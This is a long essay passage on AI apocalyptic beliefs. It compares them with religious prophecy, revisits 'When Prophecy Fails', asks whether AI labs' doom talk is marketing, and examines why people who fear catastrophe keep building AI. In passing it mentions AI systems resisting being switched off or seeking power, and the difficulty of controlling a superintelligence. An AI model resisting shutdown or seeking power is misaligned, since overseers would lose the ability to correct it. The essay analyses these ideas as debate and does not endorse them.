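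1. The belief that AI will soon destroy or perfect the world has the form of a religious apocalyptic belief.
2. Beliefs of that form are unreliable.
3. The belief about AI is therefore unreliable.

To support the first premise, Thelot describes a six-stage pattern common to most millenarian beliefs, which are beliefs that the world will soon be totally transformed, usually after upheaval. The stages are a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. AI seems to fit all six, partly because Thelot takes the utopia from optimists such as Kurzweil and the threat from pessimists such as Yudkowsky. Some people believe in both. Others expect only one, so their beliefs lack either the beginning or the end of the pattern.

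The pattern is also very broad. Thelot's illustrations of the threat and the rescue include an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Asteroids sometimes hit the Earth, so a prediction can match much of the pattern and still describe a real physical danger.

A long record of failed predictions supports the second premise. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, and Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, observes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. Suppose that 200 such predictions have failed and none has succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next one a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. Raising that to Hubinger's 10% would require evidence about 22 times as likely to appear if the prediction were true as if it were false. That standard is demanding but can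 be met, for example by a positive result from a medical test that detects 90% of cases and gives false alarms for 4% of healthy people.

The record of failed apocalyptic predictions can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would be left to add it. Survivors will therefore always find that every such prediction failed, however much danger they were in. This excuse doesn't apply to predictions of a messiah's return, because people would have been there to notice if one had come true.

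A bigger difficulty is deciding which predictions belong in the count. AI warnings look hopeless when grouped with biblical prophecies and much more credible when grouped with engineers' warnings about their own products. How a prediction was made matters more than the form it takes. Someone who calculates the end of the world from scripture would get the same date whether or not computers had improved. Kurzweil and Moravec, as Geraci acknowledges, point to actual technological achievements, and their forecasts would have looked much worse if computing had stalled in 1990. That evidence supports their predictions about machines far better than their predictions about uploading and resurrection.

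Rejecting a claim solely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but later experiments confirmed that benzene is a ring.

The origin of a belief does matter when someone's word is the main evidence for it. A thermometer stuck at 20°C gives no reason to believe that the room is at 20°C, although it might be. Most people who heard Hubinger's 10% estimate could not check it and had to decide how far to trust his judgement. If they learned that he would have said 10% whatever the models could do, they should ignore the number. Such a debunking argument removes one reason for a belief without giving a reason to believe the opposite, so they would have to rely on the other evidence about AI, which might point to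 a higher or a lower risk.

Sceptics' beliefs can have psychological origins too. People who assume that next year will resemble this one may do so out of habit, or because the alternative frightens them. If a psychological explanation were enough to refute a belief, it would refute theirs as well.

### Harder cases

If apocalyptic form made a belief unreliable, apocalyptic beliefs about subjects other than AI should be unreliable too. The table compares five beliefs about a catastrophic or final change.

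| Belief | Does it promise a better world? | Main grounds | What should lower confidence in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Book of Revelation | Yes | A prophet's vision | Nothing specified |
| Kurzweil's singularity | Yes | Trends in computing, plus claims about minds and identity | A long stall in computing, or evidence that copying a mind is impossible |
| AI will probably kill everyone | No | Arguments about goals and control, plus experiments on present models | Reliable ways to control more capable systems |
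| Nuclear war could destroy civilisation | No | Tested weapons and known arsenals | Disarmament, or evidence that societies could recover |
| Climate change will do severe damage | No | Physics and temperature records | Lower emissions, or less warming than models predict |

The religious reading does not easily fit people who expect ruin and no salvation. Ancient apocalypses consoled people who were suffering by telling them that God would soon put things right, but a forecast that everyone will die offers no such comfort. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Most people who warn about AI deny that disaster is either inevitable or necessary. They warn because they think people can still prevent it, whereas early Christians did not try to prevent the Last Judgment.

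Fear of nuclear war has apocalyptic features, including a sudden end, little warning and a few people who could decide everyone's fate. Since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used a Doomsday Clock to show how close it thinks the end is. These features did not make nuclear weapons safe for governments to ignore, so the second premise is false as a general rule about form. But there is less direct evidence for the danger from AI, because two bombs had already destroyed two cities by 1947, while nobody has ever observed a superintelligence.

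*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares the predictions of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and raises the concern that implicit religious narratives have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the danger of AI relative to climate change. Ord may be wrong about AI, but he may have ranked it higher simply because he was comparing threats to humanity's entire future, and climate change can do terrible damage without ending it. Climate scientists do have better evidence, because they can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, while AI researchers have no comparable records for machines that don't exist yet. Thin evidence makes an estimate of AI risk less certain in both directions, so it doesn't show that the risk is small.

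The religious comparison is most helpful for understanding the parts of the outlook that don't follow from the technical evidence. Faster computers give no reason to think that a simulation of a dead parent would be that parent, or that the universe has a destiny. They also don't explain why so many people ignore the outcomes between paradise and extinction, or why some engineers think they were chosen for a special role in history. A culture steeped in Christian stories about the end of the world may well make these ideas feel natural.

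The comparison with religion is much less useful for understanding technical mechanisms. It doesn't help settle whether an AI system with almost any goal would resist being switched off. It also doesn't account for estimates that depend on conditions, such as the forecasting panel's separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress. Revising an estimate doesn't always make it more credible, since prophets have often recalculated a predicted date after it passed. A revision is more convincing when the forecaster said beforehand what would change the estimate, and when good news changes it as readily as bad.

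### After the date passes

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, seemed to show that believers respond to a failed prophecy by believing more strongly. It described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted a great flood on 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them first. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning she reported a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. According to the psychologists, the believers had avoided publicity before but then began to seek converts. The case became a classic illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

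Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, found a different story in Festinger's newly unsealed papers. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) shows that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's messages told her to spread the news, and her follower Charles Laughead published the prophecy in a magazine. The researchers' own notes describe members working hard to convert five visiting teenage boys.

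The researchers also helped produce the events they reported. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry" and thought he had a special spiritual role. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

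The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings contain no defense of the prophecy. Other studies found similar results. Researchers who watched a Pentecostal group after its prediction of an apocalypse failed in the early 1960s saw no surge in recruitment, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment. Kelly adds that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because groups that collapse leave fewer traces to study.

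The historian Aaron Gulyas replied in The Debrief, reasonably, that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general, and that a flawed study does not refute the theory of cognitive dissonance. Kelly answers the first point by saying that the psychologists had set out to test belief in one specific prophecy, and that this belief did not last. But he goes a little too far in calling every major claim in the book false, because the group did defend its new explanation for several days, and he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted.

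The dispute also matters to rationalists. A LessWrong post, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, points out that Yudkowsky relied on Festinger's book in an essay called "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". The essay argues that after a disappointment the moderate members leave first, so the remaining group becomes more extreme. This can happen even if nobody becomes more convinced. If five members are 90% sure of a prophecy and five are 30% sure, the average is 60%, and it rises to 90% when the doubters leave. The idea may still be right, but it needs a better example now that its best-known one has been discredited.

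This research applies most directly to AI predictions with firm dates, such as Kurzweil's and Vinge's for around 2030. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is harder to refute, because it also implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade.

If AI has not killed everyone by then, some people may say their warnings prevented it, much as Martin said her group's light had stopped the flood. Unlike Martin, they could be right. Before 2000, engineers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail. Programmers spent years fixing them, few serious failures followed, and people still argue about how much the repairs mattered. Forecasters can make such arguments easier to settle by saying in advance which measures would reduce the risk and by how much, so that others can check whether anyone took them before the deadline.

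## Is the talk of doom and salvation marketing?

In October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as hyping its products as so good that they're bad. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman made the same charge about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic described as better than people at getting past security systems.

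The accusation that this talk is marketing can mean at least three things. Leaders of AI companies might not believe what they say. They might believe it and also profit from saying it. Or they might all be sincere, while commercial interest determines which people end up running laboratories and which of their beliefs persist there. Showing that someone is sincere refutes only the first of these.

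### How expectations attract money

The sociology of expectations studies how predictions about a technology change what people do in the present. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), the field's main idea is that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Suppose a founder promises that AI will transform medicine. Investors who believe this supply money for chips and salaries, good graduates go into AI because it looks important, and officials start asking the founder for advice. The resulting models are better, so the next investor finds the promise easier to believe.

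Warnings that AI could overpower humanity can excite some investors, because an AI capable of that must be very powerful. But the same warnings may also bring in regulators or persuade people to prevent the takeover.

Once a promise has attracted money, people have to keep it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that Bareis and Katzenbach, who studied national AI policies, call this "lock-in", because investments require returns. Anthropic, for example, has raised $141 billion and committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company can hardly pay the difference unless much of the growth it expects happens.

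*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation that keep attracting money but are set too far ahead for anyone to check. Their vagueness helps them survive. If insulin had failed, the failure would have been hard to explain away because the drug had a narrow purpose, but a company that misses AGI can redefine it. This is a fair point about definitions, but the paper also treats AGI as a fiction without technical feasibility, and a promise that nobody can check yet may still be true. Some of the industry's warnings can now be checked. *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, an April 2026 column in the newsletter Platformer, cites Mythos's discovery of unknown flaws in decades-old software as a sign that executives had been honest about new risks.

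Scholars call a promise a sociotechnical imaginary when institutions adopt it and the public comes to share it. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who developed the idea, define imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. They had governments in mind, such as that of the United States, which promoted nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" programme. An imaginary also includes a view of how people ought to live, and once it is established, people stop seeing the future it describes as one option among several. The definition excludes visions of ruin, since it covers only desirable futures, but Oldenburg and Papyshev extend the term to include them.

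### Two essays compared

Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, applies the concept to companies by comparing two essays from 2024. Altman posted *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, on 23 September. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, at least ten times as long, followed in October. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both.

One is self-exemption, in which an author rejects prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes grandiose talk about AI, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. Barkett also cites Altman's concession that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", but this fits less well because it admits some risk without rejecting prophecy.

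Altman and Amodei also make the arrival of powerful AI look inevitable. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and writes that the path to the next one "is paved with compute, energy, and human will". He sums up decades of rival research programmes and huge investments in three words, "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that humanity "was already headed" towards democracy and Enlightenment values and that AI can get it there sooner. Barkett objects that such sentences present the decisions of particular companies and investors as a course of history that nobody chose.

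Barkett calls the next move qualified acknowledgment, which means admitting a problem and then explaining why it won't matter much. Altman writes about jobs, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists obstacles to faster science, guesses that AI could still speed up major biological discoveries at least tenfold, and asks "Why not 100x?" But he doesn't explain every problem away. He expects today's economic system to stop making sense eventually and thinks nobody has done a good job of imagining its replacement.

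Both essays imply that the companies are indispensable. Neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" can mean either humanity or the company. Amodei ends by writing that we can "play some small role" in making his vision real. Barkett argues that an executive has no need to praise his own company if he describes a wonderful future that only a few companies can build.

Barkett argues that two rival chief executives with different temperaments wrote such similar essays because their companies are in the same position, without accusing either man of bad faith or claiming that their predictions are wrong. That explanation is a lot to rest on one person's reading of two texts. Hopeful essays for a general audience might resemble each other whoever wrote them. A better test would have several readers look for the same moves in essays by optimistic academics who own no AI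 company. Finding them there too would suggest that they come from the genre rather than from the companies' position.

Some of Barkett's details are also wrong. Barkett quotes Amodei's 2024 essay as calling grand visions "quasi-religious", but Amodei used that word in 2026. Barkett also counts two mentions of Anthropic in the 2024 essay, but there are at least four, including one where Amodei explains why the company rarely talks about AI's benefits.

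This account also makes it hard to see what an innocent essay would look like. An executive who praises the company is promoting it, and one who doesn't mention it is implying that it is indispensable. Ignoring the risks counts as hype, and admitting them counts as absorbing criticism. Barkett does offer one usable test, which is whether an author's caution narrows the claims that follow.

### Amodei's warnings against grandiosity

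Amodei gives four reasons for usually saying little about the benefits of AI. First, he thinks market forces will deliver many of them anyway, while people can still change the risks. Second, he thinks companies that praise AI sound like propagandists, and that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting what you own. Third, he considers it dangerous to view companies as shaping the world unilaterally. Fourth, he worries that a science-fiction tone brings in unstated assumptions about which future people should want.

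This caution does narrow his claims. He rejects an overnight singularity, names five things that would limit even a very intelligent machine, and describes the whole essay as guesses. Barkett gives these hedges too little weight, most obviously with "eternal 1991", Amodei's phrase for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they gained at the end of the Cold War. Barkett reads it as a forecast of permanent triumph, but Amodei presents it as an optimistic result of a difficult strategy, and a few paragraphs earlier he writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

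In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes the same criticism of people who share his fears. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The standard argument for it is that training teaches AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He says people who rely on this argument mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. A company that used fear only as marketing would have little reason to publish this.

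Barkett's point about inevitability is stronger. Amodei writes that powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and that stopping or even substantially slowing it is untenable. He may be right, and whether this justifies building it is a separate question. But the idea is obviously useful to a company, because nobody can blame it much for something that would have happened anyway.

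### What bluffing and sincerity predict

If executives were bluffing, their behaviour should differ from that of sincere people in several situations.

| Situation | If leaders are bluffing | If leaders are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Before they have anything to sell | They show no interest in extinction | They already fear it |
| In private | They drop the subject | They say much the same as in public |
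| When warnings become costly | They stop | They continue, perhaps more quietly |
| Other companies that sell AI | They copy any warning that attracts customers | They warn or reassure according to their own opinions |

Some AI leaders voiced these fears before they had AI products to sell. Shane Legg called AI his main worry for the century in 2011, and Altman wrote about extinction months before OpenAI existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, that they told Altman and Elon Musk beforehand that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. This is their own account, but it fits the founders' reading habits at the time. Still, an early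 belief in the danger doesn't rule out ambition. In June 2015 Altman said in public that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" before then.

Private statements also suggest that the talk is not just marketing. The fears in OpenAI's founding emails match what Altman was publishing at the time, although he was also courting a rich backer who shared them. The lab researchers who spoke to Jasmine Sun off the record, with no product to promote, were gloomy about jobs.

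Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton resigned to give a warning. Resigning normally means giving up pay, which someone who only wanted to sell AI would not do. The evidence would be stronger if the people who left published what they gave up, since a dramatic exit can also bring fame and other offers. Resignations are also better evidence about staff than about chief executives, who have mostly stayed.

Many people who give these warnings do not profit from AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares mention academics, members of Congress and Lina Khan, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15% in 2023, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Yudkowsky and Soares do have a book to sell, but they want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and that message would not help a company sell AI. Meanwhile, some of the biggest sellers of AI play the danger down. Jeff Bezos called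 the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. If warnings of doom helped sell AI, these companies would probably use them too. A small laboratory might still gain from looking more careful than its rivals, so this evidence counts more against an industry-wide marketing strategy than against one company using the warnings as branding.

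Altman's record is the best evidence for the cynical view that this talk is marketing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and several other concerns but left out extinction. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" in a post that also called fear of AI "justified". Platformer's writer, who is engaged to an Anthropic employee, found the request hollow from someone who had spent a decade warning about AI.

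Someone who honestly changes their mind should change what they tell every audience at about the same time, so Altman's omission in Congress looks more like tailoring. But he left out the frightening possibility of extinction, which he would surely have mentioned to senators if he were using it to impress the powerful.

Anthropic's prospectus also shows what a company says when money is at stake. Its risk section is 90 pages long (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length is poor evidence that Anthropic believes the warnings, because investors can sue over a danger that a company left out, so careful lawyers would include extinction whether or not anyone expected it. The filing's emphasis is more informative.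 Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about AI, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission "but also sound as much as possible like a normal company".

Anthropic's pitch to investors relied more on promises than on warnings. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises it as a claim that Anthropic leads the market for business AI and intends to transform the world with it. Mowshowitz found that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger fears recursive self-improvement. Talk of salvation therefore fits the marketing hypothesis much better than talk of doom does, though executives may sincerely believe in both.

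Warnings have also become bad for business. Before Anthropic's IPO filing, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that the filing would name public hostility to AI as a key risk to the business. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the British politician Darren Jones responded to the alarm by calling for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in April 2026 that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that "our positive message will win over time". She evidently thought fear was the weaker sales pitch. Anthropic's researchers were still warning people five months later, with the share sale approaching.

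A more sophisticated version of the accusation is that big companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Platformer reports that OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union, which doesn't fit that accusation. Anthropic has supported some regulation, but Amodei points out that two state AI transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His support for restricting chip exports is easier to explain by self-interest, because the restrictions handicap Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

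### How interest selects sincere beliefs

For most of these people, the evidence contradicts the claim that they are bluffing. Amodei's case is fairly clear. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged Amodei's essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". Altman's beliefs are harder to establish because he adjusts what he says to the occasion. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry imposed the story of doom on everyone else, but even he thinks its leaders have come to believe a related myth, that they are geniuses whose technologies most people cannot understand. The evidence also supports the claim that these people profit from their beliefs, at least the hopeful ones.

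Incentives can shape the beliefs of a whole industry without anyone lying. If a hundred people in 2015 were equally afraid of AI, fifty might conclude that nobody should build it and fifty that careful people should build it first. Investors could fund only the second group, so ten years later every founder of an AI laboratory would sincerely believe that careful people should build it first. Something like this happened to Yudkowsky and Altman, who shared a fear and drew opposite conclusions from it. The same selection can continue inside a company, as people who decide that the work should stop resign and those who think it can be made safe get promoted.

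Direct evidence for this kind of selection is thin, because nobody has followed a group of worried people from before they founded or joined companies. But selection explains why the leaders' opinions suit their businesses so well, which neither bluffing nor simple sincerity does. Amodei holds that the danger is serious but not inevitable, that nobody can stop the technology, and that the law should intervene as lightly as it can for now. These views may all be correct, but a company that trains frontier models also needs its leaders to hold them, since it could not easily carry on if they thought that doom was certain or that a halt was feasible. Amodei writes that the prospect of "literally trillions of dollars per year" makes even simple restraints hard to pass. He is describing politics, but the same money could affect what people in his own industry find persuasive.

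Outsiders can allow for this by comparing each statement with the speaker's interests. Courts have long given extra weight to admissions that harm the person who makes them. Today, an executive who says that AI might kill everyone invites regulation, lawsuits and public anger, so that statement deserves more trust than his assurance that nobody can stop AI or that his company is the right one to build it. Huang's comparison of AI to a microwave oven deserves as much suspicion as those assurances, because his company sells the chips.

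## Why do people who fear catastrophe build the technology anyway?

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that less than a week after Coxon resigned, Amodei said he agreed with him far more than he disagreed, yet set out a plan for continuing to develop AI. Both men take the danger seriously, so they disagree mainly about what someone who fears it should do. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published reasons for carrying on.

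### The standard justification

In its Charter of 2018, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) offers a longer defence along similar lines. Neither company set out a formal argument, but the usual reasoning has three premises:

1. Other developers will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
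2. A careful developer at the frontier makes a good outcome more likely.
3. Taking part does not speed up the race enough to cancel that gain.

If all three are true, a careful developer that cares only about the outcome should take part. Someone who thinks it wrong to risk other people's lives without asking them could accept all three and still refuse.

Anthropic makes the claim about other developers most openly in a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. The company calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier. One objection is that this belief helps to make itself true, since every company that acts on it gives the others another rival. *What if we just didn't build AGI* describes a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think the race is mad, but nobody wants to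 be the one urging caution. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks the laboratories to stop posing as "the reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology", because they could build useful products without heading towards anything that threatens humanity.

Defenders can reply that the premise is only about what happens if one company leaves. That claim is hard to deny today, because several companies know how to train frontier models and would carry on. But it gives no company a reason to oppose stopping together, and it doesn't settle when superintelligence will arrive. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040.

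Anthropic argues that a careful developer needs frontier models because the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. It also argues that researchers have to see how those methods change with scale, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them can produce convincing evidence of it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly reports that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models.

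Critics answer that competition makes the companies less careful, and both companies have since weakened promises they made. OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Euronews (2026) noticed that this promise is missing from the company's new principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further, but he gives no trigger and does not promise to stop competing.

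Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause training if the risks became too high. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company has removed the pledge. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), since February 2026 the company has promised to delay development only if it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. In a close race, every laboratory could decide that it is not clearly in the lead, and none would have to delay.

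Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in the summer of 2026, describes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* how the company's position changed. Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Anthropic can defend this change with its original argument, because a company that stopped alone would lose the influence it hoped to use. Zarkesh credits the company with useful alignment research, good precedents on transparency and sincere effort, but worries about this reasoning because people who believe their company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to compromise on safety whenever caution might make it lose the lead.

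This defence also can't hold for every company that uses it, because they may all be careful but can't all be more careful than the others. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, and Sutskever later left OpenAI and founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

Anthropic wrote that if alignment turns out to be essentially unsolvable, it is essential that nobody develops very advanced AI, and its own job would be to sound the alarm. It also said developers should act as though this might be the case until they have enough evidence that it isn't. But it warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. The evidence that should make the company stop could therefore arrive too late.

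The premise about speed is the hardest to test, because testing it requires comparing the real world with one in which these companies never existed. Nobody has measured how much a careful laboratory, or an extra year of preparation, lowers the risk of catastrophe. If the laboratory lowered it by 2 percentage points and each extra year lowered it by 3, the laboratory would do more harm than good by bringing powerful AI forward more than eight months.

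Salon (2024) argued that no group had done more to accelerate the race than the people who fear it, since they helped found and fund the companies and popularized the idea of AGI. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race in three ways: by advancing the frontier itself, by pressuring OpenAI and Google, and by helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, complains that the company's 2023 defence omits its founders' and funders' incentives to accelerate and how other laboratories would respond.

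In reply, Anthropic can point to its early restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude only after the best public models had narrowed the gap. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta would probably have led the field, and their leaders might have worried less about catastrophe. These points have some force, but they support joining a race much more than trying to win it.

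### The security dilemma

Samuel Marks, who backed Coxon in September 2026, wrote in a post that developers continue because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible developers would misuse the technology or build it less safely (reprinted in Revkin, 2026, *Are We Cooked?*). Gilman calls this a security dilemma, a term Marks didn't use in the post. Political scientists use the term when one country arms to make itself safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, and everyone ends up in more danger.

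The table applies the idea to two laboratories, A and B, using invented numbers. Each figure is one laboratory's own estimate of the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 95%, B: 95% | A: 70%, B: 85% |
| **A races** | A: 85%, B: 70% | A: 80%, B: 80% |

Both laboratories think the best result is for both to slow down. But each also trusts itself more than its rival, so when only B races, A sees a 70% chance of survival and B sees 85%. If A expects B to race, A should race too, because it sees an 80% chance of survival if both race. If A expects B to slow down, A should also slow down, because it sees a 95% chance if both slow down and 85% if only A races. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Reliable inspections could make slowing down rational by raising A's estimate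 above 50%, even if A's opinion of B stayed the same.

A change in A's opinion of B could have a larger effect. If A decided that B was as careful as itself, A would put the chance of survival at 85% when only B races, and slowing down would be A's better choice whatever B did. Only distrust makes racing rational in this example. Zarkesh describes a related problem at Anthropic, which has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors because a kinder view of them would make its own speed harder to justify.

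Stopping would also make sense if A concluded that nobody could control a superintelligence. A's greater care would then make no difference, because the result would be equally bad whoever won.

Profits make agreement harder. If A values the profits from racing as highly as an 11-point improvement in the odds of survival, it will race even when it is certain that B will slow down. Inspections can't fix that, though a law with large enough penalties could. More competitors also make agreement harder. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all four would keep to it would be only 41%. Revkin asked Marks why the worry was restricted to Western companies when China and other states might have programmes of their own.

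### Other reasons for staying

An engineer might reason that everyone will probably die no matter who builds superintelligence, and that resigning would only mean giving up a large salary first. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares think explanations like this contain some truth but make people sound too calculating. They believe more ordinary habits of mind play a larger part.

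One reason is that people get used to risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, and presented this as a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. Even his lower figure is 10,000 times the bridge engineers' limit. Anaesthetists similarly accepted a death rate of 1 to 10 per 10,000 cases for more than two decades from the 1950s, then cut it about a hundredfold with simple monitoring standards.

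However, the comparison with bridges leaves out what happens if the builder stops. A city that cancels a dangerous bridge has to put up with a detour, whereas Amodei believes that if Anthropic stopped, more dangerous developers would take its place. He may be wrong, but he could believe this without having become numb to the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares also blame optimism, since people who found companies tend to overrate their chances. Another cause they give is that the danger never feels quite real, because someone can accept an argument about extinction without ever picturing their friends dead. This would explain jokes such as Altman's remark in 2015 about the great companies that would come before the end. Coxon gives a similar account of OpenAI, where he thinks many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Marks wrote that senior employees are generally the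 most worried and that many staff desperately want to slow down, which fits this explanation less well. A calm manner is also weak evidence of shallow belief, since surgeons talk calmly about death too.

Engineers now often say that if they don't build superintelligence, China will. In their emails, OpenAI's founders worried about Google instead. Since people have kept the same conclusion while changing the rival they fear, some of them may have decided to build the technology before settling on a reason. The argument about China could still be a good one, even if they adopted it afterward.

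Some people admit to motives that have little to do with safety. Raffi Khatchadourian reported in the New Yorker that Hinton told Bostrom in 2015 that he could give the usual arguments for his research, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Musk said in June 2025 that AI was happening with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Even if the result was bad for humanity, he added, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Curiosity and a wish to be present are reasons to take part even if doing so makes the outcome worse, so neither fits the standard justification. According to Euronews, Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things".

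A few people don't regard human extinction as the worst outcome. Google co-founder Larry Page fell out with Musk over this and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

People in AI often compare themselves to the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, and Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported in 2023 that some Anthropic staff compared themselves to Oppenheimer. Hinton used to answer questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it.

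Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and several leading figures in the project were refugees from fascist Europe. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, thought that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one.

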